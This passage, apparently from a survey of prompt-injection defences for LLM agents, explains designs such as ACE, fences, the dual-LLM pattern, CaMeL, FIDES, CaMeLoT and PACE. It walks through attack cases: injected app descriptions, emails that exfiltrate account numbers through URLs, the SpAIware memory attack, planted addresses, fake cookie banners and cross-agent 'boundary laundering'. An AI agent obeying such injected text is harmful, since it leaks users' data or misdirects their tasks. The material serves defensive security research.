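Context minimisation addresses hostile text in the user's request. The user may be the attacker or may have pasted something from a malicious website. Plan-then-execute doesn't help, because the model makes its plan from that request. In the paper's example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and includes text meant to win a huge discount. The model translates the request into a database query for current offers. The program then deletes the customer's message from the context, and the model writes its answer from the query results alone. Willison says he is slightly confused by this pattern, but thinks it would work if the results could not contain any of the customer's text. The message still shapes the query, so the developers also need to restrict which queries the model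 can write.

### Planning without reading the app descriptions

A planner usually needs to know which tools exist, and a stranger may have written their descriptions. *ACE*, a paper from the 2026 NDSS security conference, assumes that an attacker controls an app on the user's device, including its description and everything it returns. Li, Mallick and colleagues designed the paper's system, Abstract-Concrete-Execute, in response to attacks they found against an earlier system, IsolateGPT.

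In their tests, a user wanted to compare fares from two apps, MetroHail and QuickRide, and QuickRide was malicious. An instruction in QuickRide's description made IsolateGPT's planner leave MetroHail out. An instruction in its output made the system report an inflated fare for MetroHail. A false warning about criminal use of fare apps made the system stop before it had called MetroHail at all. Abstract-Concrete-Execute works in three phases:

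1. **Abstract.** The planning model receives the user's request and, optionally, a trusted description of the environment, but nothing about individual apps. It invents the apps it would need, such as a file reader and an email sender, and specifies what each takes in and returns. It then writes a short program that uses them, in a restricted form of Python.
2. **Concrete.** Another model matches the invented apps to installed ones. It judges each pair separately, so one app's description can't be used to discredit a rival. Code then checks the program against the user's rules about where data may go. For example, it rejects a plan that passes financial data to an email app with clearance only for personal data. If no set of matches passes, the system stops with an error.
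3. **Execute.** Each app runs in its own container and receives only the data for its step. The program treats whatever comes back as a value of a declared type, and no model uses it to choose the next action.

When Li and colleagues repeated one of the attacks, QuickRide returned a sentence instead of the price the program required. The user got an error for QuickRide and the correct fare for MetroHail.

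The team also tested the system on two prompt injection benchmarks. In 1,054 cases from InjecAgent, it never called the attacker's app. In 2,000 trials from Agent Security Bench, it called the attacker's app three times, each time because the app suited the user's request, not because of the injection. The apps in both benchmarks were crude simulations, and neither benchmark checked whether the final answers were right, so the results are mainly evidence about control flow.

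The three exceptions also show that a malicious app with a fitting description can legitimately be chosen for the plan and then receive whatever data the plan sends to that step. The data rules limit the damage, but Li and colleagues offer no formal proof that their check catches every forbidden flow, because Python's behaviour is too complex.

### Fixed plans, fixed tool lists and revised plans

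Not every agent that makes a plan gets the protection that John's email address had. IsolateGPT writes a detailed plan at the start, but then discards the order of the steps and keeps only a list of permitted apps. A model chooses each next app after reading the output of the last one. With a fixed tool list, hostile text can still influence how often the agent uses each tool, in what order and for what purpose. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to two harmless-looking commands, for finding and moving files. A prompt injection could still get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. In the schedule example, a list that allowed reading the calendar and sending email would not stop the assistant from emailing the attacker.

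A plan that the model revises after reading untrusted content may offer no more protection than an ordinary agent loop, because hostile text can add new actions to the revision. Del Rosario and colleagues include re-planning loops among the advanced forms of plan-then-execute, so a buyer can't tell from the pattern's name whether a product has this weakness.

What the planner reads matters more than when it plans. If Baya's program fails, a model rewrites it using only the old code and a restricted error report, with no data from the website. f-Secure, an earlier system that *SPA* (2026) compares with other defences, continues to generate steps during the task but keeps untrusted results away from its planner. Both can therefore plan again without letting a stranger add to the plan. Neither approach helps when a user asks the agent to do whatever the manager's latest email says, because the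 actions have to come from the email.

Other systems use a plan only to check an ordinary agent. In *PlanGuard* (2026), a separate planner receives the user's instruction and the tool definitions and produces a reference set of calls. The agent then runs as usual, and PlanGuard blocks any tool that is not in the set. If the agent calls a permitted tool with unexpected arguments, a verifier decides whether the call fits the user's intent, partly from the agent's stated reasoning. The agent wrote that reasoning after reading the hostile text, so this part of the defence again relies on judgement.

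*ActGuard* (2026) is looser still. It argues that nobody can predict a whole task at the beginning, so the agent predicts only which tools could plausibly come next. This prediction doesn't bind the agent, but serves as a baseline for auditing its next action. The agent also bases the prediction on a history that may already contain hostile text. A security rule that only required agents to plan before acting would allow all of these designs. To exclude the weaker ones, the rule would have to specify what the planner may read and require the program to refuse any call outside the plan.

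### Removing tools at the first untrusted read

That refusal matters because the model that carries out a planned step, such as summarising an email, may still be able to call other tools. A fence prevents this by withdrawing tools from the agent before or as it first reads untrusted content. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses fences using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

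In Dongol's basic example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It also has a tool for fetching web pages, which this task doesn't need. The email contains an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's site, with the account number added to the web address. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker gets the number. Every tool call has to pass through code called the monitor. With a fence, the monitor withdraws the fetching tool when the agent reads the email, and blocks the call if the model still tries to fetch the page.

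To prove that this is secure, Dongol defines security by comparing the agent with a reference agent, which runs the same plan under the same monitor but has a model that never obeys untrusted content. A traditional definition, noninterference, requires that nothing the attacker observes depends on the user's secrets. That would rule out an assistant that answers meeting requests with Alice's free times, even if she wants it to.

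A leak, in this framework, is a pair of runs in which the attacker does the same thing but can tell two values of the secret apart. For runs r₁ and r₂ with secrets s₁ and s₂, there is a leak if

Sec(r₁) = s₁, Sec(r₂) = s₂, Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂).

Sec(r) is the secrets in a run, Act(r) is the content the attacker supplies, and Obs(r) is what the attacker observes. The real agent is relatively secure if, whenever it has a leak between secrets s₁ and s₂, the reference agent also has one when it starts with the same memory and trusted inputs. So an injection may let the attacker distinguish two secrets only if some input could have distinguished them through the task itself.

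Suppose Alice's assistant sends her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker who writes "send your calendar" gets the calendar, but a genuine meeting request would have got it too, so the agent passes. If the attacker also asks for a password-reset code and gets it, the agent fails, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

The definition is more lenient than it may look, because the reference agent can use a different email for each pair of secrets. Dongol gives the example of a task that tells the attacker whether a single guess at a secret is right. An injection that reveals the whole secret still meets the definition, since for any two secrets, some guess would have distinguished them. A stricter version, uniform relative security, rules this out, and fences have been proved to meet it too.

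### The fence theorem and its conditions

The fence theorem states that an agent is relatively secure if, at the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. This holds for any plan and any wording the attacker uses. The proof matches the agent with the reference agent step by step. Whenever the model follows an injected instruction, the monitor silently refuses the call and the reference agent waits. In every other step they act identically, so the attacker observes the same messages from both.

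The theorem also depends on these conditions:

- Each injection is a single tool call. A longer injected program might instead overwrite a value that the plan later sends.
- The model obeys on a schedule that is independent of the user's secrets and of the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the messages that get through, but not their timing or the refused calls.
- If the agent runs indefinitely, the model must not go on obeying injected instructions for ever, because the plan would then never advance.

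The product must also match the mathematical model. Every tool call and every untrusted read must pass through the monitor. Showing Alice a reply must not load an image from the attacker's site. The attacker must not be able to write to any source that the plan treats as trusted, so a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders counts as untrusted.

That last requirement is a problem in the schedule example. A fence that withdrew the sending tool when the assistant opened the calendar would stop the attack, but it would also keep John from getting the schedule. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and can't send the schedule either. As Dongol points out, a monitor that refuses every call is trivially secure, so developers have to test separately whether the agent can still do its job.

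Finer-grained tools can restore some of the lost function. In one of Dongol's examples, a mail server offers a separate sending tool for each recipient, and the fence allows only the one that Alice's request needs. Applied to the schedule, this would let the email go only to John. The theorem would then cover only injections that don't try to email John.

### Where to put the fence

A plan can include a step that locks the sending tool, instead of having the monitor withdraw the tools automatically. Dongol shows that the lock works only if this step comes at the right point in the plan.

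- **Late fence.** The agent reads the email, then a secret, then locks the tool. An injected call can send the secret just before the lock.
- **Middle fence.** The agent reads the email, locks the tool, then reads the secret. The secret is safe, but an injected call before the lock can send whatever private data was already in the agent's memory, such as something kept from an earlier session.
- **Early fence.** The agent locks the tool, then reads the email. The model never has both the hostile text and the sending tool, and this order is secure against every single-call injection.

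Meta's example of an agent that gives up its ability to communicate partway through a session follows the middle order. According to Dongol's analysis, this is safe only if the agent holds nothing private when it starts browsing.

An assistant that works all day eventually needs its tools back. If the monitor returns them while an old email is still in the context, the model can follow instructions in that email, and Dongol proves that such an agent leaks. The monitor should return the tools only at the start of a fresh session that retains nothing from untrusted content. The SpAIware attack, reported in 2024, exploited memory that persisted between sessions. A malicious page got ChatGPT to store an instruction in its long-term memory. ChatGPT loaded the instruction into later conversations and displayed an image whose web address carried the user's messages to the attacker. In Dongol's model,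 the fence stops this attack if loading the memory counts as an untrusted read, as opening a stranger's email does.

### What the theorem leaves out

The proof checker Isabelle checked the whole theory, about 31,600 lines. A language model helped generate the proofs, but this matters little because Isabelle would have rejected a faulty step. There is more reason to question whether the definitions fit real agents and real harms.

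Relative security concerns only leaks, so it doesn't cover hijacking that reveals nothing. If a hidden paragraph gets the email assistant to delete the bank's messages, the attacker learns no secret and the assistant may still satisfy the definition. A fence that withdrew the deletion tool would prevent the deletion, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

The framework also excludes agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, which is how most agents work today. These agents have no plan for a reference agent to run, so there is nothing to compare them with. Dongol also leaves out systems of several agents, mistakes by the planner, and tools whose reply depends on the call, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. The attacker could read the query and tailor the answer to it.

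Even where the theorem applies, the fence may block the user's task. In Dongol's model of the attack on GitHub's connector, withdrawing the pull-request tool when the agent first reads an issue prevents the private data from leaking. But in the reported case, the user had asked the agent to deal with the open issues. That may require a pull request, which the fence would also block.

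## Dual-model and capability-based designs

In the schedule example, a fence would have blocked both the attack and the email to John Doe. A fixed plan protected the recipient only because the user had named him. Users often leave such details out, so the assistant has to take an address, a date or a file name from a document that strangers can write in, and use it in a privileged action. Dual-model designs allow this but keep the document's text away from the model that chooses the actions. Capability-based designs also record where each value came from and check that record before every tool call.

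### One model plans, another reads

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's requests, makes plans and uses the tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools, and Willison assumes it could turn hostile at any moment. The controller, an ordinary program, sits between the models. It runs the tools, stores the results and communicates with the user.

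The privileged model must never read free text that the quarantined model wrote. It works with variables, which are names for pieces of text that the controller keeps in storage. Willison's example is a request to summarise the latest email:

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the latest email and call it VAR1.
3. The controller fetches and stores the email without showing it to the privileged model.
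4. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
5. The controller pastes the email into a prompt for the quarantined model, and stores the answer as VAR2.
6. The privileged model asks the controller to show VAR2 to the user, and the controller puts the summary on the screen.

If the email were the invoice with the hidden paragraph, that paragraph would reach only a model that can't search the mailbox or send anything. That model's summary might be false or repeat the attacker's words, but it couldn't trigger a tool call.

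The variables work like placeholders in a parameterised query, because ordinary code fills them in after the privileged model has chosen the call.

Willison allows one exception, for when the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it on. The yes-or-no answers in the map-reduce pattern work this way, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat that pattern as a special case of the dual-model one.

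Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that shows stored text to the privileged model would undo the protection. The protection also depends on the user never pasting hostile text into a request. An attacker can also address the user through the summary on the screen. Willison imagines a summary that ends with a block of scrambled text containing the user's private data, along with instructions to paste it into a website to get a funny picture of a monkey.

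### Writing the task as a program

Willison's privileged model gives one instruction at a time. In the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes a complete program before any model reads untrusted content. Ordinary software then runs the program, which can call tools and quarantined models. For the schedule task, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a three-line program that reads the calendar, has a model format the entries, and emails the result to John.

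Such a program can include loops and branches, like Baya's, but it protects the email's body no better than a fixed list of actions does. Its main security advantage is that each line names the values it uses, so other software can determine that the calendar affects the email's body but not its recipient.

### A false address for Bob

A team at Google DeepMind used this kind of record to fix a flaw in the dual-model pattern. Willison (2025) recounts their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name.

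Suppose a user asks a dual-model assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the user's notes. The privileged model never reads the notes; the quarantined model reads them and returns an address. If an attacker has planted a false address for Bob in the notes, the quarantined model may return that one. The controller then stores it in a variable, and the privileged model passes the variable to the sending tool. The document goes to the attacker, even though the assistant took exactly the actions the user asked for, in the right order.

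The DeepMind team's system is called CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, who built an extension to it, describe how its parts fit together:

- **The program.** The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, without reading anything else that might be hostile.
- **The interpreter.** A piece of ordinary software runs the program and makes all the tool calls. It treats the quarantined model as a function that returns a value of a declared type, such as an email address.
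- **The tags.** Each value carries a capability tag. Its *sources* record where the value came from, and its *readers* record who may see it.
- **The policies.** Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a short Python function that examines the call, its arguments and their tags, and either allows the call or refuses it with a reason.

The division of labour also benefits privacy. Reading a document is easier than planning, so a small model on the user's own machine could do the quarantined work. The company that hosts the larger privileged model would then never receive the documents.

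Suppose that Alice makes the request about Bob. She and Bob can both open the meeting notes and the budget file that he asked for. During the meeting, someone pasted part of a supplier's email into the notes, and it contained a hidden line with a new address for Bob. A simplified program might look like this:

```
1  notes   = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
2  address = ask_quarantined("Bob's address", notes, Email)
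3  title   = ask_quarantined("document Bob wants", notes, Text)
4  file    = fetch_file(title)
5  send_email(to=address, attach=file, body="As requested.")
```

| Line | Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The notes | A shared file that includes outside text | Alice, Bob |
| 2 | Bob's address or the attacker's | The notes, through the quarantined model | Alice, Bob |
| 3 | "Budget" | The notes, through the quarantined model | Alice, Bob |
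| 4 | The budget file | The company drive, using a title from the notes | Alice, Bob |

The address has the same tag whether it belongs to Bob or the attacker, because the quarantined model took it from the notes. At line 5, the interpreter runs the policy for sending email. A policy described in Aktagon's *CaMeL* (2026), a short online summary of the system, refuses an address from an untrusted source unless the address's owner can already read the attached document. Bob can read the budget file, so the interpreter sends it to his real address, but it refuses the call if the address belongs to the attacker, who can't read the file.

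This policy is safe but narrow. If Bob asked for the file because he couldn't open it, the interpreter would block his real address too. Willison describes another policy that allows only addresses the user's settings mark as trusted. Under either policy, a working product would probably ask Alice to approve the blocked message, so its security would again depend on how carefully she reads the prompt.

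### Unseen, permitted and true

Calling such a system secure can mean that the planner never saw hostile text, that a value is permitted for a particular use, or that the value is true. CaMeL is designed to establish only the first two.

Hiding the notes from the planner protects the control flow but not the data flow, as Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) stress in adapting CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. In Alice's case, a dual-model assistant without tags would still have sent the budget to the attacker, even though its planner never saw the notes.

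The policy check can approve a value that is permitted but wrong. If the planted line had given the address of Carol, a colleague who could also open the budget file, the policy would have allowed the email. No secrets would have leaked, but Bob would not have received his document.

Neither protection ensures that a value is true. An attacker could plant a line that names last year's budget instead of this year's, and Bob would receive the wrong file even though every tag was correct. Requiring a declared type doesn't help much, because the attacker's address is also a well-formed email address. A parameterised query likewise can't check whether a visitor has typed the right postcode. Foerster and colleagues also point out that a false answer from the quarantined model can send the program down the wrong branch.

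The distinction affects what a developer has to demonstrate under a separation rule. The developer can use code and test logs to show that no untrusted text reaches the planner, but must also justify the policies to show that the system permits only appropriate uses. Showing that a value is correct requires a second source, such as Alice's own contact list.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES system. FIDES applies information-flow control, an older computer security method that labels data and restricts where data with each label may go.

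A FIDES label has an integrity part, which marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality part, which can list the people allowed to read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was. Only people who could read both pieces may read the result. For example, if Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of the two:

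{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}.

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The integrity policy allows a consequential tool call only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted. The confidentiality policy allows data to be sent out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. On its own, the confidentiality policy doesn't prevent an injection, but it limits what the injection can leak. Developers can relax the integrity policy for particular arguments, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the message.

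FIDES's planner chooses one action at a time and can read trusted results as they arrive, whereas CaMeL's produces a whole program at the start. FIDES hides a result in a variable only if showing it would make the planner's context less trusted or more confidential. The planner can open that variable, but its whole context then takes on the stricter label, and the policies may block the tools it needs next. A FIDES planner can therefore read hostile text, and the system protects against attacks by restricting what the planner can do afterwards.

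To avoid that loss of tools, the planner can ask the quarantined model a question with a restricted answer. In one example, a user wants the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one:

1. The assistant fetches the emails and hides them in a variable.
2. The quarantined model answers only whether they contain a meeting request.
3. The planner reads that yes or no.
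4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planner passes this variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

The labels also record the type of each answer, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted source while refusing free text. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks their strictest policy, since a stranger's email helped decide whether the assistant created an event. They consider the exception reasonable because one bit is very unlikely to carry an injection. But the stranger also supplied the date and the participants, and FIDES does not check whether the meeting is real.

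The formal guarantee is called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the stored data that are identical except for secrets, written d₁ ≈ d₂. Let g be the combined effect of the tool calls that the agent makes when it starts from d₁. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every such d₂,

g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂).

The guarantee is that if the agent makes the same calls with different secrets, the public results stay the same. The agent can't, for example, copy a salary into an email to an outsider. But the guarantee doesn't cover which calls the agent chooses. If an assistant emails a supplier only when a secret budget exceeds a certain figure, the supplier learns something about the budget from the email's arrival, whatever the email contains.

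The stricter standard of noninterference would cover that leak too. Costa and colleagues reject it because it would essentially forbid an agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret. Their proof also excludes information leaked through timing and assumes the model always gives the same output for the same input.

The team tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. Without policy checks, 21 attacks succeeded. With them, AgentDojo recorded three successes, but the team inspected these and judged that none was real. This is good evidence that the software enforces its labels, but weaker evidence that it would protect a real deployment. The team marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear. A company labelling its own data would not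 know all those places in advance. The attacks also came from a fixed template and did not adapt to the defence.

An agent can follow the policies and still act on poor grounds. In one banking test, an agent had to change a password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. It saw the amounts and dates, which the system trusted, while the untrusted payment descriptions stayed hidden. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description. FIDES allowed this because no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

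### CaMeLoT

CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the tool call in question, by which time the assistant may have read documents, paid for model queries and changed other records. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds an earlier check, after the privileged model writes the program and before any tool runs:

1. Software converts the program into a finite-state machine, a map of every point the program can reach and every step between them.
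2. It marks on this map which tools the program calls and where each argument comes from. Anything that the quarantined model returns counts as tainted.
3. A model checker, a program that searches such maps exhaustively, compares the map with a set of rules.
4. If it finds a path that breaks a rule, the privileged model receives a description of that path and rewrites the program.

The rules use temporal logic, which can express when something must be true. One of them is

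AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted).

AG means "at every point on every possible path", so the rule requires a trusted recipient wherever the program sends a direct message. Nikolaou and colleagues apply the rule to a program that reads a chat channel, asks the quarantined model for Bob's email address and sends Bob a message. The checker rejects the program before the assistant reads the channel, because the address would come from the quarantined model.

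A similar rule for email would reject Alice's program even if nobody had tampered with her notes. The program is the same either way, and the checker examines only the program, not the address the program will find. The checker also can't determine who has access to the budget file, so CaMeLoT relies on CaMeL's own checks for questions about readers. CaMeLoT's rules fully reproduced 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies the team tried to match. Most of the others depended on information that exists only while the program runs.

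CaMeLoT's most distinctive rules cover a whole task. Suppose that an agent in a security team opens a ticket for an incident. A rule can require that it eventually resolves the ticket or escalates it:

AG(create_ticket ⇒ AF(resolve ∨ escalate)).

An AF rule requires that something eventually happen on every path. CaMeL can't naturally enforce such a rule because it checks one call at a time, and an agent that abandons a ticket breaks the rule by not making a call. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for a ticket-handling agent, along with an unsafe plan for each. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The team deliberately chose rules that CaMeL was not built to express, so the result compares the range of rules the two systems can enforce, not how well they protect against injection. In a related test, the unsafe instruction came from the user,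 who told the agent to skip an approval because time was short.

The checker examines everything in its map of the program, but the value of the check depends on how accurate that map is. The checker assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so it can reject a safe program, but it doesn't overlook violations that extra repetitions might cause.

### PACE

FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy. That is a strong assumption for an agent that installs tools or skills (reusable sets of instructions) from a public marketplace, because the planner has to read the descriptions. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that an attacker may have written them.

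In one example, a skill that sends email always calls the same sending tool, and a text tells the model how to write the body. The safe version of the text specifies a standard template, while the malicious version tells the model to include a password from its context. A reviewer who examines only the code can't tell the two versions apart. Li and colleagues prove more generally that if a review gives the same verdict on a safe version and a leaking one, and an attacker can create a situation in which the second one leaks, the review can't soundly exempt either version from runtime checks.

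PACE therefore makes its decision immediately before each tool runs, when the host software has the exact arguments and can still stop the call. PACE combines two checks.

The host converts the user's authenticated request into a permission that limits the agent's actions by purpose, resource, arguments, budget and duration. No model output can widen this permission. The host then uses a description of the tool, called an effect schema, to work out what a tool call would do, and compares those effects with the permission.

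The host keeps a graph of the data that has moved between tools and looks for a route from a secret or an untrusted source to an unsafe effect. If it finds one, it tries to break the route, usually by blocking the new call, because it can't undo earlier ones.

Li and colleagues define a certified version, which enforces both checks, and a more permissive one, which they used in all their experiments. The permissive version can restore a call that the path check blocked if the authority check approves it. It can also apply certain repairs without rechecking the repaired call, and let some low-impact calls through without full authority. The team may have wanted this flexibility because the path check proposed a cut for 5,842 of 6,647 calls on one benchmark.

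The proofs and the measurements therefore apply to different versions of PACE. An adaptive attacker, allowed 50 attempts per case, reached 21 of 30 forbidden goals against an undefended agent and none against the permissive version. With only 30 cases, the attacker's true success rate against that version could still be as high as 11%. All 30 goals were also outside what the user had authorised, so the test covered only attacks that the authority check should be best at stopping.

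Even the certified version covers only the paths that the host can represent. The host may fail to recognise a secret if the model rewords it or a tool makes a hidden call. Alice's request also contains neither Bob's address nor the name of the file, so PACE's host can't derive a precise permission from it without a trusted record of who Bob is and what he asked for.

### Who writes the labels and rules

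| System | What must be trustworthy | Who writes the rules |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The user's request, the interpreter, and the tags on tool results | Developers or customers write a policy function for each tool |
| FIDES | The user's messages, tool descriptions, data labels and policy engine | Whoever deploys the agent labels its data and sets the policies; the team's tests used three general ones |
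| CaMeLoT | Everything that CaMeL relies on, the conversion of programs into maps, and the record of where values come from | Developers write the temporal rules; a model may propose extra ones for a task, which code checks and translates |
| PACE | The channel for user requests, the software that derives permissions, the effect schemas, and the code that intercepts every call | Developers write the schemas and general rules; software derives the permissions from each request |

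These systems all rely on people to label data correctly and anticipate which uses are safe, rather than on the quarantined model to resist an injection. The CaMeL team listed the work of writing and maintaining policies among the system's main limitations. Willison says he is deeply nervous about anything that requires end users to think about security policies, which he still finds hard after two decades in the field. Tallam and Miller (2025) add in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that a company with hundreds of tools could end up with inconsistent and duplicated policies.

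A single wrong label can matter as much as a missing policy. An administrator might reasonably mark the company's meeting notes as trusted because only employees can edit them, but this would also make the supplier's pasted text trusted. If the email policy checked only whether the address came from a trusted source, CaMeL would then send the budget to the attacker without asking Alice. The confidentiality policy in FIDES would still block the email, because it checks whether the recipients are permitted to read the file, regardless of where the address came from.

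## How untrusted data still steers separated agents

Even when every label is correct, a stranger keeps some influence over an agent that has to use the stranger's text. A residual channel is a path by which untrusted content still affects a separated agent's behaviour or output. An attacker can use one to put a wrong value into a call the user wanted, or to choose between actions already in the plan. Hostile text can also reach the planner or the user by a route the developers thought was safe. And an observer can work out a secret from the timing or number of the agent's messages, or from the requests it refuses.

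### Wrong values in permitted calls

A user asks an assistant to summarise the week's supplier emails and send the summary to the finance team. The plan fixes the tool and the recipient. One supplier's email contains a hidden line claiming that a rival supplier has changed its bank account. The model that writes the summary includes the new account number, and the finance team receives it from a colleague. Untrusted data can still alter the email's body, as in the schedule example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. The developers could at least use the map-reduce pattern from the same paper and give each email to a separate copy of the model. The false claim would then appear under the name of the supplier who sent it, so the finance team would have more reason to doubt it.

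A quarantined model can also return a false answer to a narrow question. For example, a program uses it to find the cancellation deadline in a supplier's contract, then puts the date in the user's calendar. The real deadline is 31 May, but hidden text in the contract gives 30 June, and the model returns that date. The user misses the deadline even though the answer was a valid date from the right document.

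False answers can also leak secrets. In the dual-model agents that Dongol analyses, the attacker controls how the quarantined model answers, and the answer may depend on anything the model receives with the question. If an assistant asks the quarantined model to draft a reply to a stranger's email using the user's private notes, a malicious email can make the model quote the notes in the draft. The privileged model never reads the email or the draft, but its plan sends the draft to the attacker.

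CaMeL-style tags stop this leak. Dongol proves that if the monitor blocks every outgoing message that contains a private value, the agent is secure however the quarantined model behaves, as long as outsiders can't see the blocked requests. But a legitimate reply also draws on the notes, so the monitor blocks that too, and the proof therefore covers only an assistant that never replies to anyone.

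### Choosing between planned actions

An assistant that sends only one of two fixed messages can still leak private information. In another of Dongol's cases, the program sends 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer to a question. Both numbers are public, so either message passes the tag check. But if the quarantined model also has the user's notes, a hostile email can tell it to answer yes when the notes mention a planned merger and no when they don't. The attacker learns from the digit whether the notes mention a merger, and could send more emails to find out other things.

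CaMeL has a strict mode that also tags a value with the conditions that led to it. In this mode, the digit would count as private because the notes helped determine it. Dongol leaves analysis of this mode to future work.

Foerster and colleagues use the name branch steering for attacks that push an agent down a path its plan already contains. They studied it in computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and control a computer by clicking and typing. Tags are hard to apply to these agents. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but a click's coordinates don't show whether it will log the user in, delete a file or open an advertisement. The team therefore ran CaMeL without any data-flow policies, which makes the results a worst case for dual-model designs.

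A planner that can't see the screen has to plan for whatever might appear there. The average plan had 213 lines of code, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, 5 calls and 4 branches for the simulated office tasks in AgentDojo. About 24 of the 40 branches depended on a quarantined model's output. Each of those outputs gives an attacker a chance to influence which path the agent takes, even though the planner wrote every path.

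### Fake cookie banners

The attacker in this study can't reach the planner, but controls part of what the agent sees, such as an advertisement, a forum post or a whole website. Foerster and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the task and the tools and can roughly predict the plan. That is a strong assumption for an unusual task. It is much weaker for the first few steps on a website, because nearly every plan starts by looking for a cookie banner to dismiss. The main attack exploits this routine:

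1. The attacker places an advertisement that looks like a cookie banner.
2. The program asks the quarantined model to find the button that accepts cookies.
3. The model returns the position of the button in the advertisement.
4. The program clicks there, and the browser opens the attacker's website.

Many sites check where their advertisements lead. The team got around this by placing a fake banner on the original page that leads to a harmless site with no such check. There, a second fake banner leads to the attacker's page. The program follows both banners because it runs the same search on every page, with no information about which page it has reached.

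In a different attack, the team altered the pixels of a banner at the top of a page on drugs.com. The user wanted the site's database of natural products. The quarantined model, a small open model called UI-TARS, instead returned the position of a link to a particular drug, saying that the drug was a natural product. The team needed access to the model's internal numbers to compute the pixels. They demonstrated the attack on one page, which shows that it is possible but not how often it would work.

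The team tested two countermeasures. DOM Consistency has another model compare each proposed click with the page's code. For ordinary image banners, that code labels the area as an advertisement. HTML5 banners let the advertiser supply the code, and the fake cookie notice then replaces the label. Multi-Modal Consensus adds a second model, usually from a different company, which compares the screenshot with the quarantined model's answer. The altered pixels defeated this check because the screenshot looked normal and the answer sounded reasonable.

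DOM Consistency flagged the image-banner attack in six of ten runs, and Multi-Modal Consensus flagged the HTML5 attack in five of ten. Both also raised false alarms on three of eight harmless browser tasks, each attempted up to five times, because they mistook real cookie banners for fake ones. The samples are small, but both the detection rates and the false-alarm rates are poor. Foerster and colleagues describe the checks as a best effort because an attacker can also deceive the models the checks rely on.

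In some runs, a stricter search limited to elements such as buttons stopped the image-banner attack, because an advertiser who can supply only a picture and a link can't create a real button.

How much an attacker can achieve depends on the plan. One false answer is enough to redirect the agent or make its task fail. To steal money, the attacker needs a task that already includes a payment, an agent that is logged in at the right moment, and at least two false answers that agree, such as one about the recipient and one about the confirmation button. To steal data, the attacker needs a plan that both reads and sends information. The agent cannot take actions that are not in the plan. Separation therefore prevents the worst attacks on most tasks, but an attacker can still easily send an agent to the wrong website.

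### Instructions that cross between agents

Companies increasingly build systems in which one agent delegates parts of a task to others. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested whether such a system is secure if every agent runs CaMeL. The test system had an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, and used GPT-5.2 for every model. One database row contained an instruction to send the data to an outside address.

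1. The user asks the orchestrator to send Julie a summary of all the job applicants on Slack.
2. The orchestrator's program gets the records from the database agent. The privileged models of both agents never see the records, so neither agent's plan changes.
3. The program has a quarantined model summarise the records. It then pastes the summary into a request to the notification agent, asking it to send this text to Julie.
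4. The notification agent treats the whole request as coming from its user. Its privileged model reads the injected instruction and writes a program that messages Julie and also emails the data to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes a trusted instruction to the next. They used no data-flow policies, but a rule requiring a trusted recipient might not have helped, because the notification agent would have treated the attacker's address as part of its user's request.

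They also prove that in any hierarchy of at least two agents with at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request allows that data to change an agent's plan. The proof assumes only that users can ask for fairly ordinary combinations of tool calls. Running CaMeL separately in each agent still prevents attacks that have to change the plan of the agent that first reads the hostile text, and it blocked all five attempts at one such attack.

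Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits every request between agents into a message and a set of variables. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the message but not the contents of the variables. The interpreter blocks any message that depends on a tool's output, and it keeps the tags on variables as they pass between agents. The notification agent would receive an instruction to send the supplied content to Julie, and the summary would arrive in a variable.

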